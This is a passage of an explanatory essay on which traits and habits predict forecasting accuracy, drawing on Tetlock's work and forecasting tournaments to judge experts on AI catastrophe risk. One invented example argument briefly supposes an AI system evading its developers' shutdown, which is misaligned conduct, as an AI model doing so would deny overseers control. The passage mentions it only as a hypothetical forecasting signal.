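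It was also a largely separate advantage. The correlations between the knowledge tests and the matrix puzzles were only 0.05 and 0.08, so people who were good at one were hardly more likely to be good at the other. If two unrelated traits each have a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, the best combination of them has a correlation of

√(0.22² + 0.22²) = 0.31

Mellers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy when they used intelligence, knowledge and open-minded thinking together. At that level, the higher scorer of two random forecasters is more accurate about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for intelligence or knowledge alone. An intelligent person who has also studied the subject can be expected to forecast slightly better than someone with only one of these advantages.

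The link between knowledge and accuracy may partly reflect reverse causation, because people who enjoy forecasting read more news and so learn more. But knowledge still predicted accuracy when the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, so the link was not just due to knowledgeable people updating their forecasts more diligently.

Other data are less favourable to knowledge. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations for knowledge of only 0.10 and 0.11 in the two groups from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Among 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project over four years, they found correlations of 0.10 for knowledge and 0.27 for intelligence. The correlations for the three annual knowledge tests were 0.18, 0.24 and 0.10, and they varied partly because different people took each test. The result in which knowledge tied with intelligence is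 therefore the most favourable to knowledge and is not typical.

These tests also measured whether someone was well informed about the world, so a person could score highly by reading a good newspaper every day. Their results support listening to people who follow AI closely, but they can't show whether ten years of specialised research improves judgment further.

### Tetlock's comparison of specialists and non-specialists

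Philip Tetlock had examined that question before he helped to lead the Good Judgment Project. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected 82,361 forecasts from them over about two decades. The forecasts covered up to five years ahead. In 1988, for example, he asked how likely it was that apartheid would end without violence and that a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

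A typical question in *Expert Political Judgment* had three possible outcomes. Someone who knew nothing could give each a probability of one third and earn a Brier score of 0.67 whatever happened. The book reports that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, barely did better than this strategy. Experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer.

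Tetlock asked each expert questions inside and outside their own field, so he could compare specialists on a region with educated people who specialised in something else. The specialists were no more accurate. In his *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that we reach diminishing returns to knowledge "disconcertingly quickly". Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished political scientists would read an emerging situation better than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

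Some reports overstated Tetlock's findings. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) concluded that experts don't exist, and Peters, in *Dice 1, Experts 0*, told readers that tossing a coin would work better. But Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, and the experts beat them. In his review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins objects to the common summary because, although the experts were bad, other people were worse. Together, the two comparisons suggest that accuracy improves as a person goes from knowing very little to being well informed, and then levels off.

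Experts who were well calibrated in their own field also tended to be well calibrated outside it, with a correlation of 0.39. Some of what makes a person's judgment good therefore carries over from one subject to another. Tetlock put a lot of weight on thinking style, especially whether people relied on one big idea or many small ones.

Forecasting questions may also give specialists too little credit. In a response to Tetlock's book published by Econlib (2005), an economist who studies how economists' beliefs differ from the public's admired the work but admitted that people could easily read it as a refutation of his own. Both can be right, because researchers have little reason to ask a question if every specialist is sure of the answer. Forecasting tournaments therefore tend to leave out the things that specialists know and other people get wrong. For example, someone who thinks that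 programmers write out an AI system's behaviour line by line will misunderstand most of the arguments about risk. An expert can correct this mistake even if she is no better than a well-read outsider at estimating the probability of catastrophe.

### Academics forecasting in their own fields

Political events might be an unfair test because they depend on so many accidents. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) gave 208 academics a test much closer to their research. The academics predicted how hard online workers would try at a simple task, pressing two keys, under 15 different incentives. These ranged from payment for each unit of work to psychological encouragement.

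The academics as a group came closer to the true results than non-experts, who included students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy. The academics' average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts.

In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change*, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) report on two tournaments they ran. Teams of social scientists received past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, then made forecasts for each month of the following year. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the past average would continue. They were also no more accurate than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public.

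Scientists with expertise in the subject they were forecasting did better than those without it. This result is some of the best support for the case for subject expertise, and it differs from Tetlock's finding about regional specialists. It also means that scientific training alone is not enough. A social scientist who studies polarisation has an advantage in forecasting polarisation over one who studies something else. By the same reasoning, expertise in one part of AI may not extend to every question about its risks, so it is important to ask which specialists count as experts on a given question.

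### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

*Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues, 2015) compared intelligence analysts' forecasts with those of the Good Judgment Project on the same questions. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a group estimate of its probability. The project's best method was about a third more accurate than the analysts' market. This result is the basis for many people's belief that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified reports. If true, that would seriously weaken the case for subject expertise.

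*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) argues that this result is often misinterpreted. The winning forecasts came from an algorithm that pooled the project's survey forecasts, not from individual superforecasters, and the researchers compared them with a market in which analysts apparently traded very little. The project's own prediction markets did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the 30% may therefore come from a better method of combining forecasts rather than from more accurate individual forecasts.

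Leech and Yagudin also caution against treating top forecasters as uniformly good. In another tournament, Yagudin's team earned a relative Brier score four times better than an officially selected team of "top forecasters". Leech and Yagudin say their starting assumptions were mixed: common sense favours experts, but Tetlock's work counts against experts on politics, and they know from experience that some people are unusually good at forecasting.

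Even in the corrected comparison, analysts with professional training and secret information did no better than amateurs when both groups used markets. But most of the amateurs were highly educated and free to read up on each question. The result is what one would expect if accuracy levels off once people are well informed. It doesn't support ignoring specialists in favour of forecasters who know nothing about the subject.

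### Degrees, citations and reputation

The public seldom sees experts' knowledge tested, so people usually look at degrees, publications, job titles and confidence, which predict accuracy less well than knowledge does. Among the 515 forecasters Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed, those with an advanced degree were no more accurate than those with only a first degree.

Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question from 1 to 5. These ratings had a reliability of 0.97, which means some people consistently rated themselves higher than others did, but their correlation with accuracy was 0.00. Tetlock's experts rated how relevant their own expertise was, and those ratings had no significant link with calibration either.

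Citations have a mixed record as a predictor of accuracy. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one study of medical forecasts in which the h-index had no correlation with accuracy, and another in which the correlation was 0.15. The first study also compared physicians working on a clinical trial with independent observers. The physicians were slightly worse at predicting whether the treatment would work, although the difference could easily be due to chance. They knew more about the trial but may also have hoped it would succeed. Researchers who work for the companies building AI systems could have a similar problem.

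Reputation among colleagues seems a more promising guide, because specialists can tell when someone is less capable than their CV suggests. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some researchers identify experts by asking their peers, and see a danger in treating an expert's style of reasoning, instead of results, as the standard. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested reputation in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as public health, ecology and biosecurity. The specialists briefly introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected themselves and each other to perform, from 0 to 10. They answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers as a group and answered again.

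People agreed closely about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though some had heard only a one-minute introduction. But these ratings did not reliably predict who gave accurate answers. In the table, a positive number means that people with a higher reputation were more accurate.

| Workshop | Specialists | Before discussion | After discussion |
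|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Melbourne) | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity (Christchurch) | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Burgman and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot identify the most accurate people and that only testing can. None of the correlations between reputation and accuracy is statistically significant, but in a group of 20 only a correlation above about 0.44 would be, and a handful of questions measures accuracy poorly. The average correlation of 0.18 is close to what the tournaments found for knowledge and intelligence. If that figure is right, the more respected of two specialists is the more accurate about 56% of the time. So reputation may well carry some information, although far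 less than the specialists believed.

Discussion was more useful than status. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after discussion, and in nearly every case the group's average answer was then about as good as its most respected member's, or better. In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced people improved a lot once the group had clarified the questions, because they needed to understand what they were being asked before they could use their knowledge.

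Fame is a worse sign of good judgment than reputation among colleagues. Tetlock asked his experts how often they advised policymakers, consulted for governments or businesses, and gave interviews. The more in demand they were, the more overconfident they tended to be, with a correlation of 0.33. By the formula used earlier, the more famous of two random experts would be the more overconfident one about 61% of the time. When he counted media mentions instead, the correlation was 0.26. Journalists may prefer guests who sound certain, or attention may make people more certain. Either way, the AI experts the public hears most often are likely to be more confident than their less famous colleagues.

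Overconfident forecasters can still beat cautious ones, as Clara beat Anna in the earlier example. When a famous expert predicts certain doom or certain safety, it is sensible to move the probability towards the middle but still consider the expert's reasons.

A short test would be more informative than any of these cues. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people who were overconfident about their answers to a political knowledge quiz also made worse forecasts. The correlation was about 0.15 in magnitude, slightly stronger than the one between forecasting accuracy and the number of correct quiz answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein consider how organisers might identify good forecasters in a public tournament on existential risk, where many questions would take decades to resolve. They expect knowledge tests that also measure confidence to be moderately useful, and degrees, publications and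 self-ratings to be of little use. A journalist can apply the same idea in an interview by asking an AI researcher what current systems can and cannot do, and how sure she is of each answer, then checking the answers before deciding how much weight to give her views on catastrophe.

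## The case for an open-minded thinking style

An AI researcher could be brilliant, know current systems thoroughly, and still misjudge the risk of catastrophe because she made up her mind ten years ago. She can use her intelligence to find flaws in opposing arguments and her knowledge to find examples that support her own. People who consider open-mindedness the most important trait think this is the main danger on a speculative question. Decades may pass before events show that she is wrong, so she has to look for evidence against her view.

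Many people in the debate have also stated their views in public, and some have chosen their jobs because of those views, so they have something to lose by changing their minds.

### Open-mindedness and its neighbours

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to seek evidence against one's own beliefs and weigh it fairly. The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Mellers and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One typical statement in such questionnaires is that people should take into account evidence against their beliefs. Another is that changing your mind is a sign of weakness, and agreeing with it lowers the score. Most of the statements are about how people ought to think, so the answers measure a person's standards more directly than their habits.

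Psychologists distinguish actively open-minded thinking from several similar-sounding traits. Openness, one of the five broad personality traits, covers curiosity, imagination and a liking for art and new ideas, but a person can enjoy strange ideas about AI without ever testing them. Need for closure is a desire to reach conclusions quickly and a dislike of ambiguity. Mellers and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.20) between need for closure and actively open-minded thinking, so some people are patient with uncertainty but still unfair to opposing evidence. Intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, is a good start, but someone can admit this and do nothing about it.

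### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favorably when they support what one already thinks. In experiments published in 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested for it in more than 1,400 university students. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke damages health. Students with high cognitive ability showed almost as much of this bias as everyone else, although they do better on many other reasoning tasks.

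This supports the claim that intelligence does not protect people from defending their own side. But Stanovich and West also found that questionnaires about thinking style hardly predicted the bias, which weakens the case for using them to find fair-minded people. Mellers and colleagues interpret the research more favourably and list myside bias among the errors that actively open-minded thinkers tend to avoid.

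The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues made a stronger claim, that skill with numbers can make the bias worse. They showed about 1,100 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Judging whether the cream works requires comparing rates. About 75% of the people who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. It is easy to conclude instead that the cream works, because 223 is the largest number. As expected, numerate people were more likely to reach the correct answer.

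Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as data on whether crime fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. On this version, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When the tempting but wrong answer suited their politics, many accepted it without doing the calculation. Less numerate people tended to get the problem wrong either way, so the gap between political groups was widest among the most numerate.

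Later attempts to repeat Kahan's experiment failed to find the extra polarisation among numerate people, so there is little basis for thinking that ability makes the bias worse. If it generally did, the most able AI researchers would be the best at explaining away unwelcome evidence, which would be a serious problem for the case for intelligence. Stanovich and West's more modest finding does not depend on Kahan's. It still implies that open-mindedness is distinct from intelligence, so we would have to look for it separately.

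### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence that thinking style matters comes from Tetlock's long study of political experts. He borrowed labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to distinguish hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to explain as much as possible with it, from foxes, who know many smaller things and improvise. A hedgehog could be on either side of the AI debate. One might base every conclusion on the principle that a more intelligent species displaces a less intelligent one, and another on the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

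Foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation that Atanasov and Himmelstein give as 0.35 in their table of results and 0.30 in their text. At 0.35, the more foxlike of two random experts is better calibrated about 61% of the time. But a person can be well calibrated just by staying close to the base rate, as the earlier example of Anna showed. Some foxes may have done well by avoiding extreme probabilities rather than by knowing which events were likely.

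Tetlock also looked at his experts' written explanations of their forecasts. Those who used more phrases such as "however" and "on the other hand" were less overconfident, with a correlation of about 0.37. Experts whose explanations recognised several perspectives and connected them were better calibrated, with a correlation of 0.31.

It is also plausible that hedgehogs go wrong because of how they treat imagined evidence. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tetlock asked experts about alternative histories. Those with a high need for closure rejected scenarios that would have proved their theories wrong and welcomed ones that would have proved them right. Almost all the evidence in a debate about the future is imagined, so a person who treats it this way can learn very little from the debate.

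### Questionnaires in forecasting tournaments

When researchers gave similar questionnaires to forecasters in tournaments, the results were much weaker. The table combines figures from Mellers and colleagues, Atanasov and Himmelstein, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. Need for cognition is a person's enjoyment of hard thinking.

| Questionnaire | Forecasters | Correlation with accuracy | Reliability |
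|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | Good Judgment Project, 2011–13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Volunteers, 2018 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Paid workers, 2019 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Need for cognition | Volunteers, 2018 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Need for closure | Good Judgment Project, 2011–13 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Being a fox (one question) | Good Judgment Project, 2011–13 | 0.09 | – |
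| Being a fox (ten questions) | Good Judgment Project, 2011–15 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

With a correlation of 0.10, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters is more accurate 53% of the time. Even this small advantage may reflect other traits. When Mellers and colleagues predicted accuracy from intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork together, intelligence and knowledge clearly contributed but open-mindedness did not. In a fuller model that included how often people revised their forecasts, the contribution of open-mindedness was barely statistically significant.

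The fox result shrank the most, perhaps partly because Tetlock measured calibration while the tournaments measured overall accuracy. His participants were also professional commentators, who may have varied more in their attachment to big theories than the tournament volunteers did.

### Why people describe themselves badly

One explanation for the weak results is that the questionnaires are unreliable, and in 2019 this was clearly a problem, as the reliability was only 0.24. If open-mindedness mattered as much to the paid workers as to the volunteers, the less reliable scale would have reduced the correlation from 0.15 to

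0.15 × √(0.24 / 0.64) = 0.09

That is still more than the 0.00 the researchers found, so unreliability is probably not the whole explanation. Correcting the first result, from the Good Judgment Project, for imprecise measurement also raises it only from 0.10 to 0.13.

Another likely cause is that people give flattering answers about themselves. Few educated people will say that they ignore evidence, and someone who does ignore it may not know. The average score in the Good Judgment Project was 5.91 out of 7, and none of the 743 forecasters scored below 4, the neutral point. When everyone claims to be open-minded, a questionnaire is little help in identifying who is. Self-rated conscientiousness was no better at predicting accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters who called themselves organised and hard-working were slightly less accurate than the rest.

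Open-mindedness scores also correlated at 0.22 with the longer Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of reasoning ability, perhaps because people who reason well know which answers sound reasonable. Intelligence may therefore explain some of the scale's small success.

Stanovich and his colleague Maggie Toplak, who had spent years using their own version of the scale, later criticised its wording. Several statements were about revising one's "beliefs", which secular people tended to read as opinions about facts and religious people often read as their faith. Religious people therefore scored lower, even if they were just as willing to change their minds about ordinary questions. The scale partly measured what people believed instead of how they held their beliefs. A similar problem could arise among AI researchers if one reads "beliefs" as her forecasts and another as her moral commitment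 to preventing harm.

### How good forecasters change their minds

Watching what people do is more informative. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed how 515 forecasters who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project revised their probabilities on 481 questions over four years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the president of Syria will lose office by a certain date, later enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her two updates, of 20 and 36 percentage points, average 28 points. The repeated 25% counts as a confirmation.

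Large updates and poor accuracy scores tend to occur together on any question that takes a surprising turn. To avoid this problem, the researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating in one half and accuracy in the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. People who updated more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.32), while those who made larger updates were less accurate (−0.45). With a correlation of −0.45, the forecaster with the smaller typical update is the more accurate of a random pair about 65% of the time, which makes update size a much better guide to accuracy than any questionnaire about thinking style.

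The researchers also divided people into four groups according to whether they were above or below the median on each habit.

| Updating style | Brier score | Error from poor calibration | Gain from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

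Most of the last group's advantage came from discrimination, so these forecasters were not just hedging. Superforecasters updated even more often and in smaller steps. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. Some of the best performers on Foretell, an online forecasting site, described much the same routine in interviews with its staff. They began with base rates or historical trends, adjusted for the particular case, and then updated often and gradually, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*.

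Frequent updating fits open-mindedness fairly well. Forecasters who frequently updated their forecasts scored higher on the open-mindedness questionnaire, knew more about politics and clicked on more news links. Their first forecasts were no better than average, but their forecasts improved as news came in.

Small updates were correlated with fluid intelligence but not with open-mindedness scores. The forecasters who made them were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues tested whether small updates themselves improved accuracy by recalculating everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates made accuracy worse by up to 4%, and enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved it by about 0.3%, so forecasters would not become more accurate by deliberately making smaller updates.

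This makes update size an unreliable sign of good judgment about AI risk. In the 2023 project that brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, both groups' estimates hardly moved in eight weeks, yet they were so far apart that at least one group must have started with a poor estimate. Someone who starts with a poor estimate and makes only small updates is being stubborn. In a tournament, outcomes eventually show who started well, but they don't for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

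Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. If AI progress brings similar surprises, a sensible person will sometimes need to make a large update.

### A limit on changes of mind

There is one test of updating that does not need an outcome. If a forecaster has taken all her current evidence into account, she can't expect her probability to go up or down on average. If she did expect it to rise, she should raise it now. It follows that the squares of her updates should add up, on average, to

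p₀(1 − p₀) − the average value of p₁(1 − p₁)

where p₀ is her first probability and p₁ is her latest. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The formula means that changes of mind should pay for themselves by reducing uncertainty. Since uncertainty can't fall below zero, the total should not exceed p₀(1 − p₀) on average.

Take a researcher who first puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Her limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she moves to 40% after an alarming result, to 5% after a disappointing product launch and to 30% after a conversation with a worried colleague, her squared updates add up to

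0.30² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.275

This is three times the limit, which suggests that she is overreacting to the latest news, although a careful thinker could get the same result by chance on one question. In a sequence of 10%, 12%, 11% and 14%, the squared changes add up to only 0.0014.

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested a related measure, which the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised, on the same 515 forecasters. Most forecasters changed their probabilities too much by this standard, and those whose changes were more excessive tended to be less accurate on other questions, with a correlation of −0.30. The tournament version differs from the calculation above because it counts the outcome as a final update. That calculation can't detect someone who ignores evidence, because a person who never updates always stays under the limit.

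### What written reasoning reveals

Most AI researchers don't publish probabilities regularly, but many publish arguments. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to look for signs of skill in tournament forecasters' written explanations. Earlier researchers had asked forecasters to tick boxes for the methods they had used. Karvetski and colleagues distrusted this because people are poor at reporting afterwards how they reached a judgment.

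The researchers looked first at whether forecasters used comparison classes, which are groups of similar cases that can supply a base rate. One tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster guessed at Kim Jong Un's state of mind, writing that he goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017, which is a first step toward estimating how often such launches happen. The researchers expected forecasters who used comparison classes to do better over many questions, although a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude base rate.

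They also distinguished two kinds of complexity. A writer can weigh conflicting considerations, using many "howevers", or pile up reasons for the same conclusion, using many "moreovers". They expected only the first kind to be associated with accuracy, because most forecasters are overconfident and one-sided reasons make them more so.

Atanasov and Himmelstein report the results from two studies:

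| Feature of the explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Uses comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighs opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Piles up supporting reasons | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Number of words | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Focus on the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

The first two features predicted accuracy best, as the researchers had expected, but giving more supporting reasons and writing more also correlated with accuracy. Some of these correlations probably reflect effort, since people who try harder may write longer explanations, which have more room for every kind of reasoning. Writing about the future correlated with worse forecasts, perhaps because the better forecasters were describing what had happened in similar cases.

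The software learned to recognise comparison classes from words such as "year", "average" and "highest", so it cannot assess whether a comparison is a good one. A human reader has to judge that, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is over which comparison to use.

### Comparing two arguments about AI

Suppose that two researchers answer the same question: before 2040, will an AI system that its developers can no longer control cause at least 1,000 deaths? Both of their answers are invented. The first writes:

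> The AI companies are in a race, and their executives want to win it. Moreover, their investors expect growth every year. Moreover, the systems keep getting more capable, so the safety teams will fall further behind. The companies will cut corners, and sooner or later people will die. I put the chance at 5%.

The second writes:

> Accidents in mines, at dams and at the Bhopal chemical plant have killed more than a thousand people, but most industries have never had one that bad. I start at a 2% chance for a single technology over this period. One AI system can run in thousands of places at once, so I go up to 8%. However, companies can usually shut down the systems they run and have strong reasons to do so, which brings me down to 5%. I would go above 8% if a system evaded shutdown for weeks outside a test.

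They give the same probability, so a reader can compare the reasoning without being swayed by the conclusion. The first researcher relies on what executives want, much like the forecaster who relied on Kim's feelings. All her reasons point the same way, and none of them explains why she chose 5%. If people will die sooner or later, it is unclear why she did not say 50%.

The second answer is easier to check. A reader who thinks mines and dams are a poor comparison, because they can't make plans, can see where the comparison enters the argument and replace it. Her two adjustments multiply the starting figure by 2.5 overall, so a reader who would start at 0.4% but accepts the adjustments should end up at 1%. The reader can also see that the opposing consideration changed her estimate. Some writers use "however" to introduce an objection only to dismiss it, which doesn't show open-mindedness.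 She also names an observation that would change her mind, so anyone can later check whether it did.

A sceptic could just as easily make the first researcher's mistakes by writing that engineers are careful, companies fear lawsuits and regulators will step in, then concluding that the risk is 0.1%.

On this evidence, the second researcher is slightly more likely to be the better forecaster. A correlation of 0.3 means the higher scorer of a random pair is more accurate about 60% of the time, or 67% if their scores differ by two standard deviations. Karvetski and colleagues also averaged each person's scores over at least ten questions, so a single paragraph is weaker evidence than this correlation suggests. And their forecasters were trying to be accurate, while a researcher writing for a newspaper may leave out her doubts to persuade readers. It is better to read several things she has written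 over a few years, including some for her colleagues, and to note the probability she gave each time and what she said would change it.

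## The case for a proven forecasting record

If some of a researcher's forecasts have already come due, checking them is a more direct way to judge her forecasting than reading her arguments. People who favour this approach think intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness matter only if they lead to accurate predictions, perhaps in combinations that nobody has measured. A record of accurate forecasts should therefore count for more than any trait that might have helped to produce it, just as an editor choosing a translator would rather see past translations than exam results.

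A record is also harder to fake than a questionnaire. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good. Someone who knows little about AI can also compare predictions with what happened, even if they would struggle to judge a technical argument.

### Past accuracy compared with other predictors

The 89 correlations that Atanasov and Himmelstein collected came from 16 manuscripts. They sorted the measures into five kinds, which run roughly from the strongest predictor of accuracy to the weakest:

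1. past accuracy
2. intersubjective accuracy, or how well a person predicts, or agrees with, other people's forecasts
3. behaviour while forecasting, such as how often someone updates
4. dispositions, such as intelligence and thinking style
5. expertise, including knowledge tests, degrees and self-ratings

The median correlation of 0.23 falls to 0.20 without the measures of past accuracy.

Intersubjective accuracy is useful because it can be measured without knowing outcomes. One common version is the squared difference between a person's probability and the crowd's. A crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so people who are close to it tend to be close to the truth. But someone who is right when the crowd is wrong gets a bad score.

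The manuscripts covered different people and questions, so Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared the measures in a single group, the 515 solo forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. As in the study of updating, they used one random half of each person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd | 0.60 |
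| Making small updates | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

They then put the measures into a statistical model that drops any measure that adds too little to its predictions. The model kept past accuracy, closeness to the crowd, the size of updates and the boldness of first forecasts. It dropped intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and education. Once we know how someone did on dozens of questions, their test scores add little to a prediction of how they will do on similar ones.

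### How stable forecasting skill is

Past accuracy is a good guide only if people who forecast well on one occasion also do so on others. The evidence that they do varies a lot in strength.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random halves of a person's questions, about 21 in each | 0.75 |
| Two sets of questions, paid workers, 2019 | 0.54 |
| Two sets of questions, volunteers, 2018 | 0.36 |
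| Rankings in the second and third seasons | 0.37 |
| Rankings in the third and fourth seasons | 0.44 |
| Experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty | 0.39 |
| Experts' discrimination inside and outside their specialty | 0.31 |

The first figure comes from an earlier analysis of the same 515 people, with slightly different random splits. It is high partly because both halves cover the same period. A forecaster who had plenty of free time that year would do well on both halves, and so would one who happened to follow the war in Syria closely, if several questions were about Syria.

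Forecasters' jobs, interests and teammates change between seasons, and so do the questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that assessments of skill become less reliable with time. AI Impacts cites a higher year-to-year correlation of 0.65, from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, and calls it impressive because some volunteers must have tired of the work. The two figures may differ because they cover different years or use different scoring. If the correlation is 0.4, the forecaster with the better record in a random pair will also do better the following year about 63% of the time, compared with about 73% if it is 0.65.

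The last two rows come from Tetlock's experts and compare different subjects instead of different dates. They also report calibration and discrimination separately, so they are not strictly comparable with the figures above them.

Part of the consistency in people's forecasting accuracy comes from diligence. The accuracy of people's last forecasts on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between random halves of the questions, compared with 0.68 for their first forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that last forecasts reflect how much effort people put into updating, which varies little from question to question. As with intelligence, the result for first forecasts is probably more relevant to AI catastrophe.

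Financial success is a weaker sign of skill. Some forecasters in the Good Judgment Project traded in prediction markets instead of stating probabilities, and the correlations between their earnings rankings from one season to the next were only 0.25 and 0.18. A fortune made from one bet on AI shares is poor evidence that the investor understands the technology well, although they may.

### The effects of training and teams

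A forecaster's record also depends on their circumstances. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others joined teams that shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

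The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, according to when people made their forecasts.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

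In the middle two weeks, trained team members scored 0.11 better than untrained people working alone, and superforecasters scored a further 0.09 better. Training and teamwork together therefore made a difference about as large as the gap between ordinary trained team members and superforecasters.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiment for all four years. The module never took more than an hour, but it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% according to their summary, and by 12% in one year's results. Simply having taken part in an earlier season made no significant difference. Someone who has been making predictions about AI for 20 years therefore doesn't deserve extra trust for that alone, and we need to know how the predictions turned out.

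Superforecasters' records may partly reflect luck. In most fields, people who come top one year do less well the next because some of their success was luck, an effect called regression to the mean. On a bell curve, the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between years is 0.65, their expected lead the next year is 0.65 × 2.4, or about 1.6 standard deviations. But in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that superforecasters showed no such decline two years in a row.

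Talent must partly explain the top forecasters' continued success, since people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back to the average. But the organisers had also put the top 60 forecasters from the first year into five elite teams, where they made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Because all 60 moved, there were no equally good forecasters left in ordinary teams to compare them with, so we can't tell how much the elite teams helped.

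A forecaster who owes her accuracy to a course and good teammates is still accurate, but the fairest comparison is with people who forecast in similar conditions. The organisers chose the superforecasters this way, taking the five best from each condition. A superforecaster's record is also a better guide to forecasts she makes in the same way than to a probability of AI catastrophe she gives in an interview, without teammates or weeks of revision.

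### How many questions a record needs

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the World Cup prediction contests in his mathematics department at the University of York. He won the first in 2010 with rough estimates, but did much worse once his colleagues started using data from football's governing bodies. A contest like this leaves it unclear whether the winner had the best probabilities or was lucky.

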